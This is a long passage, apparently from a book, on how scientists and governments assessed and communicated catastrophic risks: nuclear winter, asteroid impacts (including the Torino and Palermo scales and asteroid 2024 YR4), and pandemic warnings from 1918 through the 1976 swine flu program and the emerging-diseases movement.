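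In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that it would probably not cause a global winter, because too little soot would rise high enough. Other researchers replied that the simulated district held too little fuel to represent a dense city. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 partly supports the critics, since it rose as high as 14 miles as the sun heated it and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. But the wildfires don't show how much soot a modern city would produce.

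Congress ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee ran no models and did not estimate a death toll. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than today's arsenals could supply. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The committee found that the greatest physical uncertainty was about the fires and their emissions. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The committee recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

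Ross observes that the two sides still divide by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would discredit. That is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but it isn't evidence of how high the soot would rise. The civilian researchers also have aims of their own. *Earth in Flames* (Robock, 2025), which Robock wrote with Toon, links the dinosaurs' extinction to nuclear winter. Robock announced the book eleven days before the Academies' report, hoping the two together would remind the world of the danger of keeping nuclear arsenals.

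A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, the organization's first such study since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States abstained.

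## Asteroid impact, from a joke to a warning system

Carl Sagan's group used the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs as an example when it studied how dust might cool the Earth. The theory that an asteroid killed them was only a few years old, and it led some astronomers to ask when such an impact might happen again. A large enough asteroid could end the human species, though the chance of one arriving in any given lifetime is tiny. For most of the next decade, many people who heard about this risk found it funny. By 2025 the United Nations was passing an official asteroid warning to its member states.

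### From the dinosaurs to Congress

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two colleagues reported in *Science* that a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, held far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and the clay dated from the time the dinosaurs disappeared, about 65 million years ago. The group concluded that an asteroid roughly six miles wide had struck the Earth. In 1991 geologists identified the crater, on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula.

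A few scientists had already thought about the danger to people. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the astronomer Clark Chapman mentions a Harvard astronomer who wrote about it in 1941 and a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that planned in the late 1960s how to stop an asteroid called Icarus. Nothing came of either effort. Chapman attended the first official meeting on the subject, which NASA held at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist who had helped prove that Arizona's Meteor Crater came from an impact, led the meeting.

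The participants at Snowmass estimated a small but real chance of an impact that would threaten civilization, and discussed sending nuclear explosives to destroy the object. Their 90-page report was never published, and some people later suspected that NASA had suppressed it because of the nuclear weapons. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had been too busy to finish it.

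The public therefore heard very little until 1989. That year Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison described the meeting in their book *Cosmic Catastrophes*, and a small asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth. NASA said in a press release that the asteroid would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. The claim was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross the Earth's, but the story made headlines around the world.

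In 1990 the House science committee, at the request of the Democrat George Brown, directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them. Morrison led the study on finding them. It proposed a "Spaceguard Survey", named after a program in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, with six new telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years the telescopes would find 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometer (0.6 miles) wide that cross the Earth's orbit.

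### The giggle factor

Asteroids ought to score very high on dread, since an impact would be catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. But nobody could remember one that had killed many people. The largest in recorded history, over Siberia in 1908, flattened a forest and killed at most a couple of people. Anyone who raised the subject risked sounding like Chicken Little, who thinks the sky is falling. Columnists ridiculed Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids in a speech. Chapman calls this reaction the "giggle factor".

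Scientists were wary too. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison on the present danger from impacts, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs. NASA's head of space science, Wesley Huntress, thought work on the hazard competed with basic research for money. When NASA sent its two studies to Congress in 1993, it printed few copies and issued no press release.

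The study on deflection had made matters worse. The study group met in early 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, just after the Soviet Union broke up. Edward Teller, who had attacked Sagan over nuclear winter, attended with his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), President Reagan's program to shoot down enemy missiles. Wood argued that small, frequent asteroids were a great danger, and many participants proposed using missile-defense technology against them. The astronomers objected that objects of that size burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller also wanted to deflect a real asteroid with a bomb as practice.

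The organizers kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Many commentators concluded that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy, and some suspected astronomers of wanting new telescopes.

Sagan accepted that asteroids were dangerous but thought the proposed defense might be worse. Anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one toward it, and far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. This is a strong argument against keeping a deflection system ready but a weak one against looking for asteroids, because finding them doesn't give anyone the ability to move them. Chapman took roughly this position. He supported a larger search but opposed putting defenses on the launch pad.

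The public seems to have made the same distinction. In early 1993 Paul Slovic, whose group had mapped risks by how dreaded and how unknown they were, reported that only 25% of survey respondents had heard of the impact hazard. Once they learned about it, they mostly respected the scientists' account of the facts but were cautious about plans to act, especially military ones.

### Turning a rare catastrophe into a yearly toll

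Chapman and Morrison made the case for taking the subject seriously in *Nature* in 1994. They compared asteroids with ordinary disasters by working out an average number of deaths per year. They took the smallest impact likely to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as one that kills at least a quarter of humanity, mainly by filling the air with dust and ruining harvests. It would take an asteroid about a mile wide, and they estimated that one hits about every 500,000 years. A quarter of the world's population was then about 1.5 billion people:

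1,500,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 3,000 deaths per year

Over a 70-year life, that gave each of the world's 5.5 billion people about 1 chance in 26,000 of dying this way.

The result depends on how large an asteroid must be to cause a global famine, which scientists know only from models, as with nuclear winter. *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) gives a lower toll of "hundreds of deaths per year", similar to some ordinary natural hazards. Most of these deaths would come from asteroids one to three kilometers wide, which have a 1-in-1,000 chance of striking in any century, or once every 100,000 years on average. A toll of 300 a year would mean an average of 30 million deaths per impact, so most of these impacts would have to kill far less than a quarter of humanity.

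Even at the lower toll of 300 deaths a year, the Spaceguard Survey looked cheap. It would have cost about $300 million over 25 years, and Morrison's committee thought it could remove three quarters of the danger. Over a century, that would prevent 22,500 deaths at a cost of about $13,000 each. This assumes someone could deflect any asteroid the survey found on a collision course. Most likely, though, the survey would find that no large asteroid is coming, in which case it would save no lives and only show that nobody had been in danger.

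Critics can fairly object that no actual year matches an average of this kind, because the toll is zero in nearly every year and enormous once in a very long time. Chapman concedes that a society could reasonably spend the money on car safety instead, where the deaths are certain. He rejects only the argument that there is no hurry because the next impact is hundreds of thousands of years away, since an impact is as likely this year as in any other.

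### Jupiter and Hollywood

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter over a week. They left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small backyard telescopes. Pictures spread quickly on the World Wide Web, which was then new to most people. Jupiter is struck at least a thousand times as often as the Earth, so the event was weak evidence about the odds here. But people saw an impact as it happened, and that did far more to end the jokes than the calculation in *Nature* had.

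Before the last fragment of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker led the committee that wrote the plan, and its report was late, as his earlier committee's had been. By the time NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995, public interest had faded, and NASA recommended against starting the survey for budget reasons. The survey would have cost about $60 million over ten years.

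Two films revived the subject in 1998. In *Deep Impact*, released in May, a comet threatens the Earth and the government holds a lottery for places in the shelters. The asteroid in *Armageddon*, released in July, is the size of Texas, hundreds of times wider than anything that could plausibly hit. Chapman thought that few people remained unaware of the danger after that summer. Astronomers had also alarmed the public themselves by then.

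### The asteroid that was going to miss

In December 1997 Jim Scotti, an astronomer in Arizona, discovered 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide. Astronomers sent their measurements of its position to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the world's clearinghouse for such data. The center's director, Brian Marsden, calculated in early March 1998 that the asteroid would pass only 46,000 kilometers (29,000 miles) from the center of the Earth on October 26, 2028.

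On the afternoon of March 11, Marsden announced this in a circular to astronomers without asking anyone to check it. He described a pass closer than the Moon as "virtually certain". Reporters also read the circulars, so he had written a statement for them too, in which he called the chance of a collision small but "not entirely out of the question". Within half an hour, the press officer of the American Astronomical Society had emailed it to science journalists. Marsden gave no number for the chance of a collision, but other astronomers worked out from his figures that it was at least 1 in 1,000. A collision would have been a catastrophe for civilization, and it would have happened on a known date thirty years away.

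Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), had reason to be skeptical. In 1992 Marsden had told reporters that Comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting Earth early in the 22nd century, and Yeomans had shown that it did not. Yeomans and Chodas asked for the latest measurements and waited about two hours for them. Fifteen minutes after the measurements arrived, Chodas confirmed that the chance of an impact in 2028 was effectively zero.

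The 0.1% estimate was based on a roughly circular region of possible positions for the asteroid, with the Earth inside it. The region was actually more than a thousand times as long as it was wide, and all of it missed the Earth. Marsden had been excited to find the Earth near the middle of the range of possible distances, but that was a coincidence.

Yeomans emailed colleagues that evening: "that's zero, folks." Two of Marsden's colleagues urged him to publish the correction, but he refused, and the next morning he told reporters that he stood by his estimate. That afternoon Eleanor Helin of JPL found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which allowed a much more precise orbit. Both groups now calculated that it would miss by nearly a million kilometers, about two and a half times the distance to the Moon, and the *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

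According to Chapman, the old photographs greatly changed the expected distance but not the chance of a collision, which was already nil. Most journalists concluded instead that the photographs had ruled out a collision and that science had corrected itself. Karri Muinonen, a Finnish astronomer, later showed that measurements made by December 22, though released somewhat later, were enough to put the chance of a collision below 1 in 10⁴². No one had asked or paid the astronomers who could have done this calculation earlier to do it.

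Chapman had telephoned Marsden to press for a correction, so his account is not neutral. Marsden argued that new observations are always the best answer to uncertainty. He later found, and Chodas agreed, that on the data available in March the asteroid had about 1 chance in 100,000 of passing through a "keyhole", a small region of space where the Earth's gravity would bend its path toward an impact in 2037 or 2040. But this was roughly the chance that some unknown asteroid of that size would hit in any one year, so it could hardly justify the announcement about 2028.

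Chapman also faults Yeomans for saying "zero" so soon, because Yeomans and Chodas were working in a hurry and a plotting error had confused them. As with the reactor studies John Holdren criticized, the chance of a mistake was much greater than the probability they reported.

### The rules that followed

NASA asked astronomers to give its officials about 24 hours' notice before announcing a possible impact. Some commentators accused the agency of planning to withhold information from the public. In July 1998 it opened an asteroid office at JPL, which Yeomans ran. Marsden began to release measurements faster, so that others could check his results.

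Marsden had announced a result too soon, and in 1999 the Italian mathematician Andrea Milani tried to set a better example. His group had found that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about 1 chance in a billion of hitting the Earth several decades later. Milani asked colleagues to review the paper, waited two weeks, and put it on his website without any announcement. The moderator of an internet newsletter found it and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world reported the story.

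At a meeting in Turin that June, astronomers drafted a voluntary procedure in which experts would quickly review any serious impact prediction before its release. Milani immediately tested it on an asteroid whose details he had kept covered on a slide. The asteroid was too small and too unlikely to hit Earth to need a review under the new criteria, so he revealed the details.

The scare also got the attention of the public and NASA, which the toll of 3,000 deaths a year had not. Asteroids became the second most common subject of the public's messages to NASA's administrator, after the "Face on Mars", a hill that looks like a face in an old photograph. At a hearing in May 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer within about ten years. Astronomers passed 90% around 2011, and none of the large asteroids they have found is on course to hit the Earth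 in the next century.

### A scale for the public and a scale for specialists

The Turin meeting also endorsed a public warning scale, now called the Torino Scale after the city's Italian name. Richard Binzel of MIT designed it to do for asteroids what the Richter scale does for earthquakes. It combines the chance of an impact with its energy in a whole number from 0 to 10. This table condenses the official definitions from *Torino Scale*, a page by NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) at JPL.

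| Level | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | The chance is effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter |
| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely |
| 3, 4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
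| 5, 6, 7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat, regional (5) or global (6 and 7) |
| 8, 9, 10 | Certain collision | Local (8), regional (9) or global (10) destruction |

Binzel revised the wording of the impact risk scale in 2005. Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, reports that astronomers toned it down after five years of controversial warnings. The label for levels 2 to 4 had been "events meriting concern". The new version also included a statement that further observations would most likely bring the rating back to 0. Rayl (2005) reports that Binzel compared this to the way forecasters update a hurricane's path.

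The Torino number leaves out how soon the impact would happen, so Binzel's paper *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* recommended that astronomers always report the date with it. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) points out that an impact in 90 days gets the same number as one in 90 years. Two nearly identical cases can also fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Chesley and colleagues thought the scale's simplicity was right for the public, but that specialists needed a finer measure to decide which of many asteroids to observe.

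Their answer, the Palermo Scale, compares an asteroid with the background risk, which is the chance that any object of at least the same energy will hit the Earth before the date in question:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [ P ÷ (f × T) ]

Here P is the chance of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the average number of impacts per year with at least as much energy. For an impact of E megatons, f is 0.03 × E^(−4/5). A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background risk. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as threatening, and +2 means it is a hundred times as threatening.

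Apophis, an asteroid more than 1,000 feet wide, holds the record for the highest rating on both the Torino and Palermo scales. In December 2004 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%. Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* lists its ratings as 4 and 1.10, respectively. The Palermo rating means the risk was about 13 times the background level. Within days, astronomers found Apophis in earlier images and ruled out the 2029 impact.

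### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed the Earth two days before. Three centers, one at JPL and two in Italy, independently calculate whether new asteroids could hit the Earth, and they put the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032 at about 0.05%. An impact could have devastated a city. The chance reached 1% on January 27, 2025, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino Scale, the highest rating since Apophis.

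Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, issued its first real warning. The UN's space office sent it to the member states. JPL's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on February 18. The two Italian centers estimated 2.8% and 2.3% because they weighed the observations differently. On February 24 IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000.

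A simple model explains why the estimated chance of impact rose before it fell. Suppose the asteroid could pass through any of 100 equally likely lanes, one of which contains the Earth. Each round of observations rules out some lanes.

| Lanes still possible | Is the Earth in one of them? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | yes | 1% |
| 50 | yes | 2% |
| 32 | yes | 3.1% |
| 10 | no | 0% |

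While the Earth's lane is still possible, it makes up a growing share of the remaining lanes, so the odds of impact rise. They drop to zero as soon as observations rule that lane out. If 100 asteroids started at 1%, about 68 would drop to zero before reaching the third row. The other 32 would reach 3.1%, and one of those would hit. So the 3.1% is correct, but the earlier rise gives no reason to expect another.

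Most people would read impact odds of 1%, 2%, then 3.1% as a trend, as they would a rising fever. The news makes this more likely, because reporters write about the few asteroids whose odds climb and seldom about the many that are ruled out early. A pause in observations added to the suspense over 2024 YR4. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that a full moon stopped observations from February 9 to 15. By then the asteroid was so faint that astronomers increasingly needed very large telescopes, and their measurements brought the odds down.

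In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, Davide Farnocchia of JPL showed colleagues on February 4 a simulation of how the odds of an impact might change. He told them that the chance would probably fall below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. Impacts of this size happen about every 5,000 years, so an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting should turn up about every 50 years.

### Its peak on the Palermo Scale

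The Palermo value is computed using the asteroid's width, about 60 meters (200 feet); the speed at which it would have hit, 17 kilometers per second; and Chesley and colleagues' standard density for asteroids, 2,600 kilograms per cubic meter.

Mass: (π ÷ 6) × 2,600 × 60³ ≈ 294 million kilograms

Energy: ½ × 294,000,000 × 17,000² ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 10 megatons

Background rate: 0.03 × 10^(−4/5) ≈ 0.0048 impacts per year

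On February 18 the possible impact was 7.84 years away, so:

log₁₀ [ 0.031 ÷ (0.0048 × 7.84) ] ≈ −0.08

At its peak, the risk from 2024 YR4 was a little over 80% of the combined risk from all other objects with at least as much impact energy over the same eight years. Astronomers were still unsure of its size. Its Palermo scale value would have been about −0.5 at 40 meters, the low end of their range, and about +0.3 at 90 meters, the high end.

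The background rate matters even more. The formula implies an impact of at least ten megatons about every 210 years, based on estimates that came largely from craters on the Moon. At that rate, 2024 YR4 was slightly less threatening than the background. Farnocchia's figure was one impact every 5,000 years, which raises the Palermo value to +1.3 and makes the asteroid about 20 times as threatening as the background and the most worrying on record.

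### NASA's verdict on its own messages

NASA assigned Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship, to review how it had handled the asteroid. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) calls the response "generally a public relations success" because NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) released accurate information after a delay of a few days at most. NASA held back at first to avoid dramatizing a risk that would probably disappear. It also asked other organizations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of an impact is also a 99% chance of a miss.

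An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew it with the danger zone crossing several more countries, and smaller papers copied the error. One video included the question "Is Asteroid 2024 YR4 going to kill us all?", although an asteroid of that size could at most destroy a city. Reporters commonly asked why the odds kept changing. Borzych found that most coverage was factual, and relayed a suggestion from JPL that NASA approve a standard set of facts in advance so that they could go online immediately.

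Borzych's review is useful, but he was working for the office whose performance he was judging, and he examined emails and news articles rather than what the public had understood. People who read accurate articles may still not have understood why the odds had tripled.

The giant radar telescope at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, might have prevented the scare if it hadn't collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer whom Borzych interviewed, said its observations would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid's rating below level 3. But new telescopes are expected to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as today's do, and most of the experts Borzych consulted expect more alerts.

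After February 2025, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 rose from 3.8% to 4.3%, and the asteroid became too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports observations made with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. They reduced the uncertainty in the asteroid's 2032 position, along the line that determined whether it would hit the Moon, from about 23,000 kilometers to 720. This ruled out a lunar impact in 2032, when the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center. The team also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next 100 years.

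### Defense and public opinion

On September 26, 2022, NASA tested whether it could deflect an asteroid without a bomb. Its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft flew into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 500 feet wide that orbits a larger one. Before the crash, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. The crash shortened that by about half an hour. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

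The push changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimeters per second, so a deflection needs time to work. Over ten years, that adds up to about 850 kilometers. The change in the orbit itself roughly triples the distance, to about 2,500 kilometers, which is still less than half the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometers. A blow of the same strength would move an asteroid as light as 2024 YR4 about fifteen times as far, if it did not break the asteroid apart. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer, studied a mission that would have launched in December 2025 and told Borzych that nobody could yet prepare one that fast.

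In Pew Research Center surveys, 62% of Americans in 2018 and 60% in 2023 said that watching for asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, while 13% and 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose a priority, so these answers are weak evidence of how much the issue mattered to them. Few Americans seem to have expected a disaster. In a 2010 Pew survey, 31% thought that an asteroid would hit the Earth by 2050 and 61% thought that it would not. Even the 31% may not have had a catastrophe in mind. Their prediction came true in a sense in 2013, when an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people.

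### Why the parties did not divide

Chapman saw "no notable partisan differences" over asteroids in Congress. At the 1998 hearing, Brown and the Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, both criticized NASA for doing too little. Pew's surveys show a wide gap between the parties over whether NASA should monitor the climate, but no comparable gap over asteroids.

The simplest explanation is that nobody causes asteroids. No industry had to defend itself, no voter had to give anything up, and the search was cheap. Astronomers, aerospace companies and the Air Force all stood to gain from it. Forecasts also proved right or wrong within weeks, which left little time for rival camps to form. The ozone case suggests that having no industry to blame helped but was not essential, because chemical companies fought the theory for years and the Senate still approved the treaty unanimously. In both cases,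 acting cost little compared with the harm it might prevent, and leaders of both parties sent their supporters the same message.

This agreement has never been tested by a real deflection. A spacecraft that pushed an asteroid, but not far enough to miss Earth, would move the point of impact from one country to another, and governments would have to decide who bore that risk. A nuclear explosive might be the only practical tool against a large asteroid found with little warning, but the 1963 treaty that ended most fallout also bans nuclear explosions in space. In 1996, *The New York Times* reported that Chinese officials were resisting a new test ban because they might need nuclear bombs against asteroids.

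## Pandemic warnings before 2020

Unlike a deadly asteroid impact, a deadly influenza pandemic was within living memory when scientists began warning of another. The pandemic of 1918 and 1919 had killed tens of millions of people, yet it left little trace in public life. In 1924 the Encyclopaedia Britannica published a 1,300-page history of the century so far that never mentioned the pandemic, according to Scientific American's *The 1918 Flu Faded in Our Collective Memory*.

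### Why 1918 left so little memory

At first hardly anyone knew how many people the 1918 flu had killed worldwide. *The "Spanish" Flu and the Pandemic Imaginary* (Honigsbaum, 2023) traces how the estimates changed. A British government report put the toll at just over 6 million in 1920, a Chicago bacteriologist raised it to 21.6 million in 1927, and a 2002 study raised it to 50 million or even 100 million. More recent work lowered it to 17.4 million. But missing totals can't fully explain why the flu made so little impression. Crosby (2003), in *An Inquiry into the Peculiarities of Human Memory*, points out that industrial countries published ample statistics on their own dead, and that the flu still "never inspired awe".

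Some historians blame wartime censorship for how little the public remembers the 1918 flu. Social Science Space's *The Other Dead of 1918* (2018) rejects this, because local newspapers covered the flu thoroughly. A more common view is that the First World War overshadowed it. When American flu deaths passed war deaths in the fall of 1918, *The New York Times* ran the news as a small story on an inside page. The war must have mattered, but few people remember the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 either, though each killed a million people or more and neither coincided with a world war.

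The anthropologist James Wertsch told Scientific American that groups remember events that make a story with a beginning, a middle and an end, and that influenza has no clear origin, villain or victory. His explanation applies to all three pandemics. University of Puget Sound's *One in four Americans was struck by the influenza virus of 1918–20* summarizes Nancy Bristow's view that the flu did not fit Americans' belief in progress. Phillips (2004), in *The Re-appearing Shadow of 1918*, adds that historians in particular neglected the 1918 flu because they wrote mainly about politics, it killed few famous people, and it did most of its damage outside Europe and North America, where the leading historians worked. Medical historians preferred to write about medicine's successes.

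These accounts explain the lack of books and monuments better than they explain what families remembered. In the early 1970s the writer Richard Collier collected the memories of more than 1,700 survivors. Beiner, in *Reflections on the Past, Present, and Future of Pandemic Memory*, therefore calls it misleading to say that people simply forgot. They kept private and local memories while staying silent in public, and each new outbreak revived the subject. The renewed attention could also make people nervous. Phillips describes a British history of the pandemic, planned for 1958, that publishers refused because the 1957 flu had already frightened the public.

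### The decision to vaccinate everyone

Flu specialists still had the 1918 pandemic in mind when soldiers fell ill in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One died after leaving his sickbed for an overnight hike. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four of the soldiers, including the dead man, as swine flu. Scientists believed this type of virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. It had not circulated in people since the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it.

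The secretary of health, Joseph Califano, later commissioned a study of what happened next. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, describe how little evidence there was. Investigators found 13 sick soldiers and blood tests suggesting that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They found no person-to-person spread anywhere else in the world. Many experts also believed that a pandemic was due, but they based this on only the last three, which had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

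CDC's advisers met on March 10. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead of using it, and got no answer. CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating the whole population, 213 million people, in three months. He argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." Two days after Sencer finished the memo, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976."

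In five days a small chance had become a certainty. The million deaths also required two things to happen: the virus had to spread, and it had to be as deadly as in 1918. If the advisers' odds applied to each separately, the chance of both was:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 1 in 25

Even the lower figure could justify making the vaccine. A 1-in-2,500 chance of a million deaths means 400 expected deaths, and the program's budget was about $137 million. If the vaccine had prevented all of them, each life saved would have cost about $340,000. The argument for vaccinating everyone before the virus reappeared was weaker, because the vaccine would have had to be almost perfectly safe.

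Mathews had also given President Gerald Ford a new history of the 1918 pandemic, Alfred Crosby's *Epidemic and Peace*. Ford met with scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and announced the program the same day with both men beside him.

### Guillain-Barré and the missing pandemic

The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Vaccinations began on October 1. Soon afterward, three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but the deaths got intense coverage. Then doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis or death. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so epidemiologists had to work out whether it was more common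 than usual among vaccinated people, and they concluded that it probably was. The government suspended the program on December 16, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 extra cases in total. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 2,100 extra cases and, if one patient in twenty died, about 100 deaths. That is still fewer than the 400 deaths expected under the most optimistic odds of a pandemic in March. By December, though, the virus had been absent for ten months. The risk from each shot remained the same, but the chance of a pandemic that winter had surely fallen, and the swine flu pandemic never came.

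In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make vaccine from the decision to begin mass vaccination. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks because they grow vaccine in eggs and had to order them, but mass vaccination could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to state their assumptions in advance and answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. Experts resisted giving probabilities, which they considered unscientific, but without probabilities Ford could not tell whether the danger was growing or shrinking.

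Sencer, whom Califano had dismissed, gave his side thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). He and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but hold that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. Their best argument is that air travelers could have spread the virus across the country in the two weeks or so that a shot takes to work. Their claim that CDC had played down the 1918 pandemic is less convincing, because the second "fact" in Sencer's memo was that the virus resembled the one that had killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

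It is unclear how much the episode damaged public trust. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, though they admitted nobody had good data. They were surer of the effect on the officials involved, who still became visibly upset when they talked about it more than a year later.

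### How diseases came to be "emerging"

The swine flu affair made it risky to predict any one pandemic. In the late 1980s, with AIDS spreading, a group of American scientists began to warn of a general process instead. On May 1, 1989, the National Institutes of Health and Rockefeller University held a conference on "emerging viruses". The virologist Stephen Morse, who chaired the conference and coined the term, had organized it with Joshua Lederberg, a microbiologist and Nobel laureate. *Security, Disease, Commerce* (King, 2002) traces how their idea spread.

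In 1992 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, published *Emerging Infections*, a report by a committee led by Lederberg and the epidemiologist Robert Shope. It defined emerging diseases as distinct conditions whose incidence in people had increased, which included new viruses such as HIV and old infections that had become resistant to drugs. The report blamed crowded cities, deforestation, war, air travel and neglected public health services, and it recommended better surveillance, research, vaccines and cooperation between health agencies. Once people accepted the idea, otherwise unrelated outbreaks looked like evidence of the same danger. By 1995 CDC had started a journal on emerging diseases and the World Health Organization (WHO) had created a division for them.

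Journalists brought the idea to the public. In October 1992, Richard Preston described in *The New Yorker* an Ebola outbreak three years earlier among laboratory monkeys in Reston, Virginia. Four people developed antibodies, but none became ill. Preston asked Morse whether a virus could wipe out humanity. Morse doubted it, but said that if a virus killed one person in three, the collapse of society could make it "almost a species-threatening event." Preston's book *The Hot Zone* came out in 1994, and Laurie Garrett, a reporter at *Newsday*, hurried to publish *The Coming Plague* at the same time. In the film *Outbreak*, released in March 1995, a monkey carries an African virus to a town in California, and the army prepares to bomb the town. Two months later, news broke of a real Ebola outbreak in Zaire, which killed about 250 people.

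These stories gave people a vivid picture of a disease that was unlikely to cause a pandemic. Ebola kills a large share of its victims in a horrifying way, but it spreads through contact with body fluids, mostly from people already very sick. Influenza spreads far more easily but frightens people much less. Morse himself complained that *The Hot Zone* was "written like a movie script."

### Health as national security

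King mainly criticizes how the campaigners won political support. Congress had repeatedly cut public health budgets, so the campaigners argued that foreign diseases threatened American security and trade, which also gave them access to defense money. The Institute of Medicine made this argument in the title of a 1997 report, *America's Vital Interest in Global Health*. In 2000 the Clinton administration declared AIDS a threat to national security.

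King calls this strategy shrewd but objects that it treated poor countries as sources of infection to watch and as markets for American drugs and vaccines. King also says it gave little attention to the poverty and weak health services that let diseases spread. Ebola and West Nile virus fascinated Americans although they had caused few cases in the United States. King does not show that a purely humanitarian appeal would have raised as much money, and the earlier cuts suggest it would not. But the criticism helps explain why interest in an outbreak depended so much on whether it might reach America.

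### Four alarms and what people made of them

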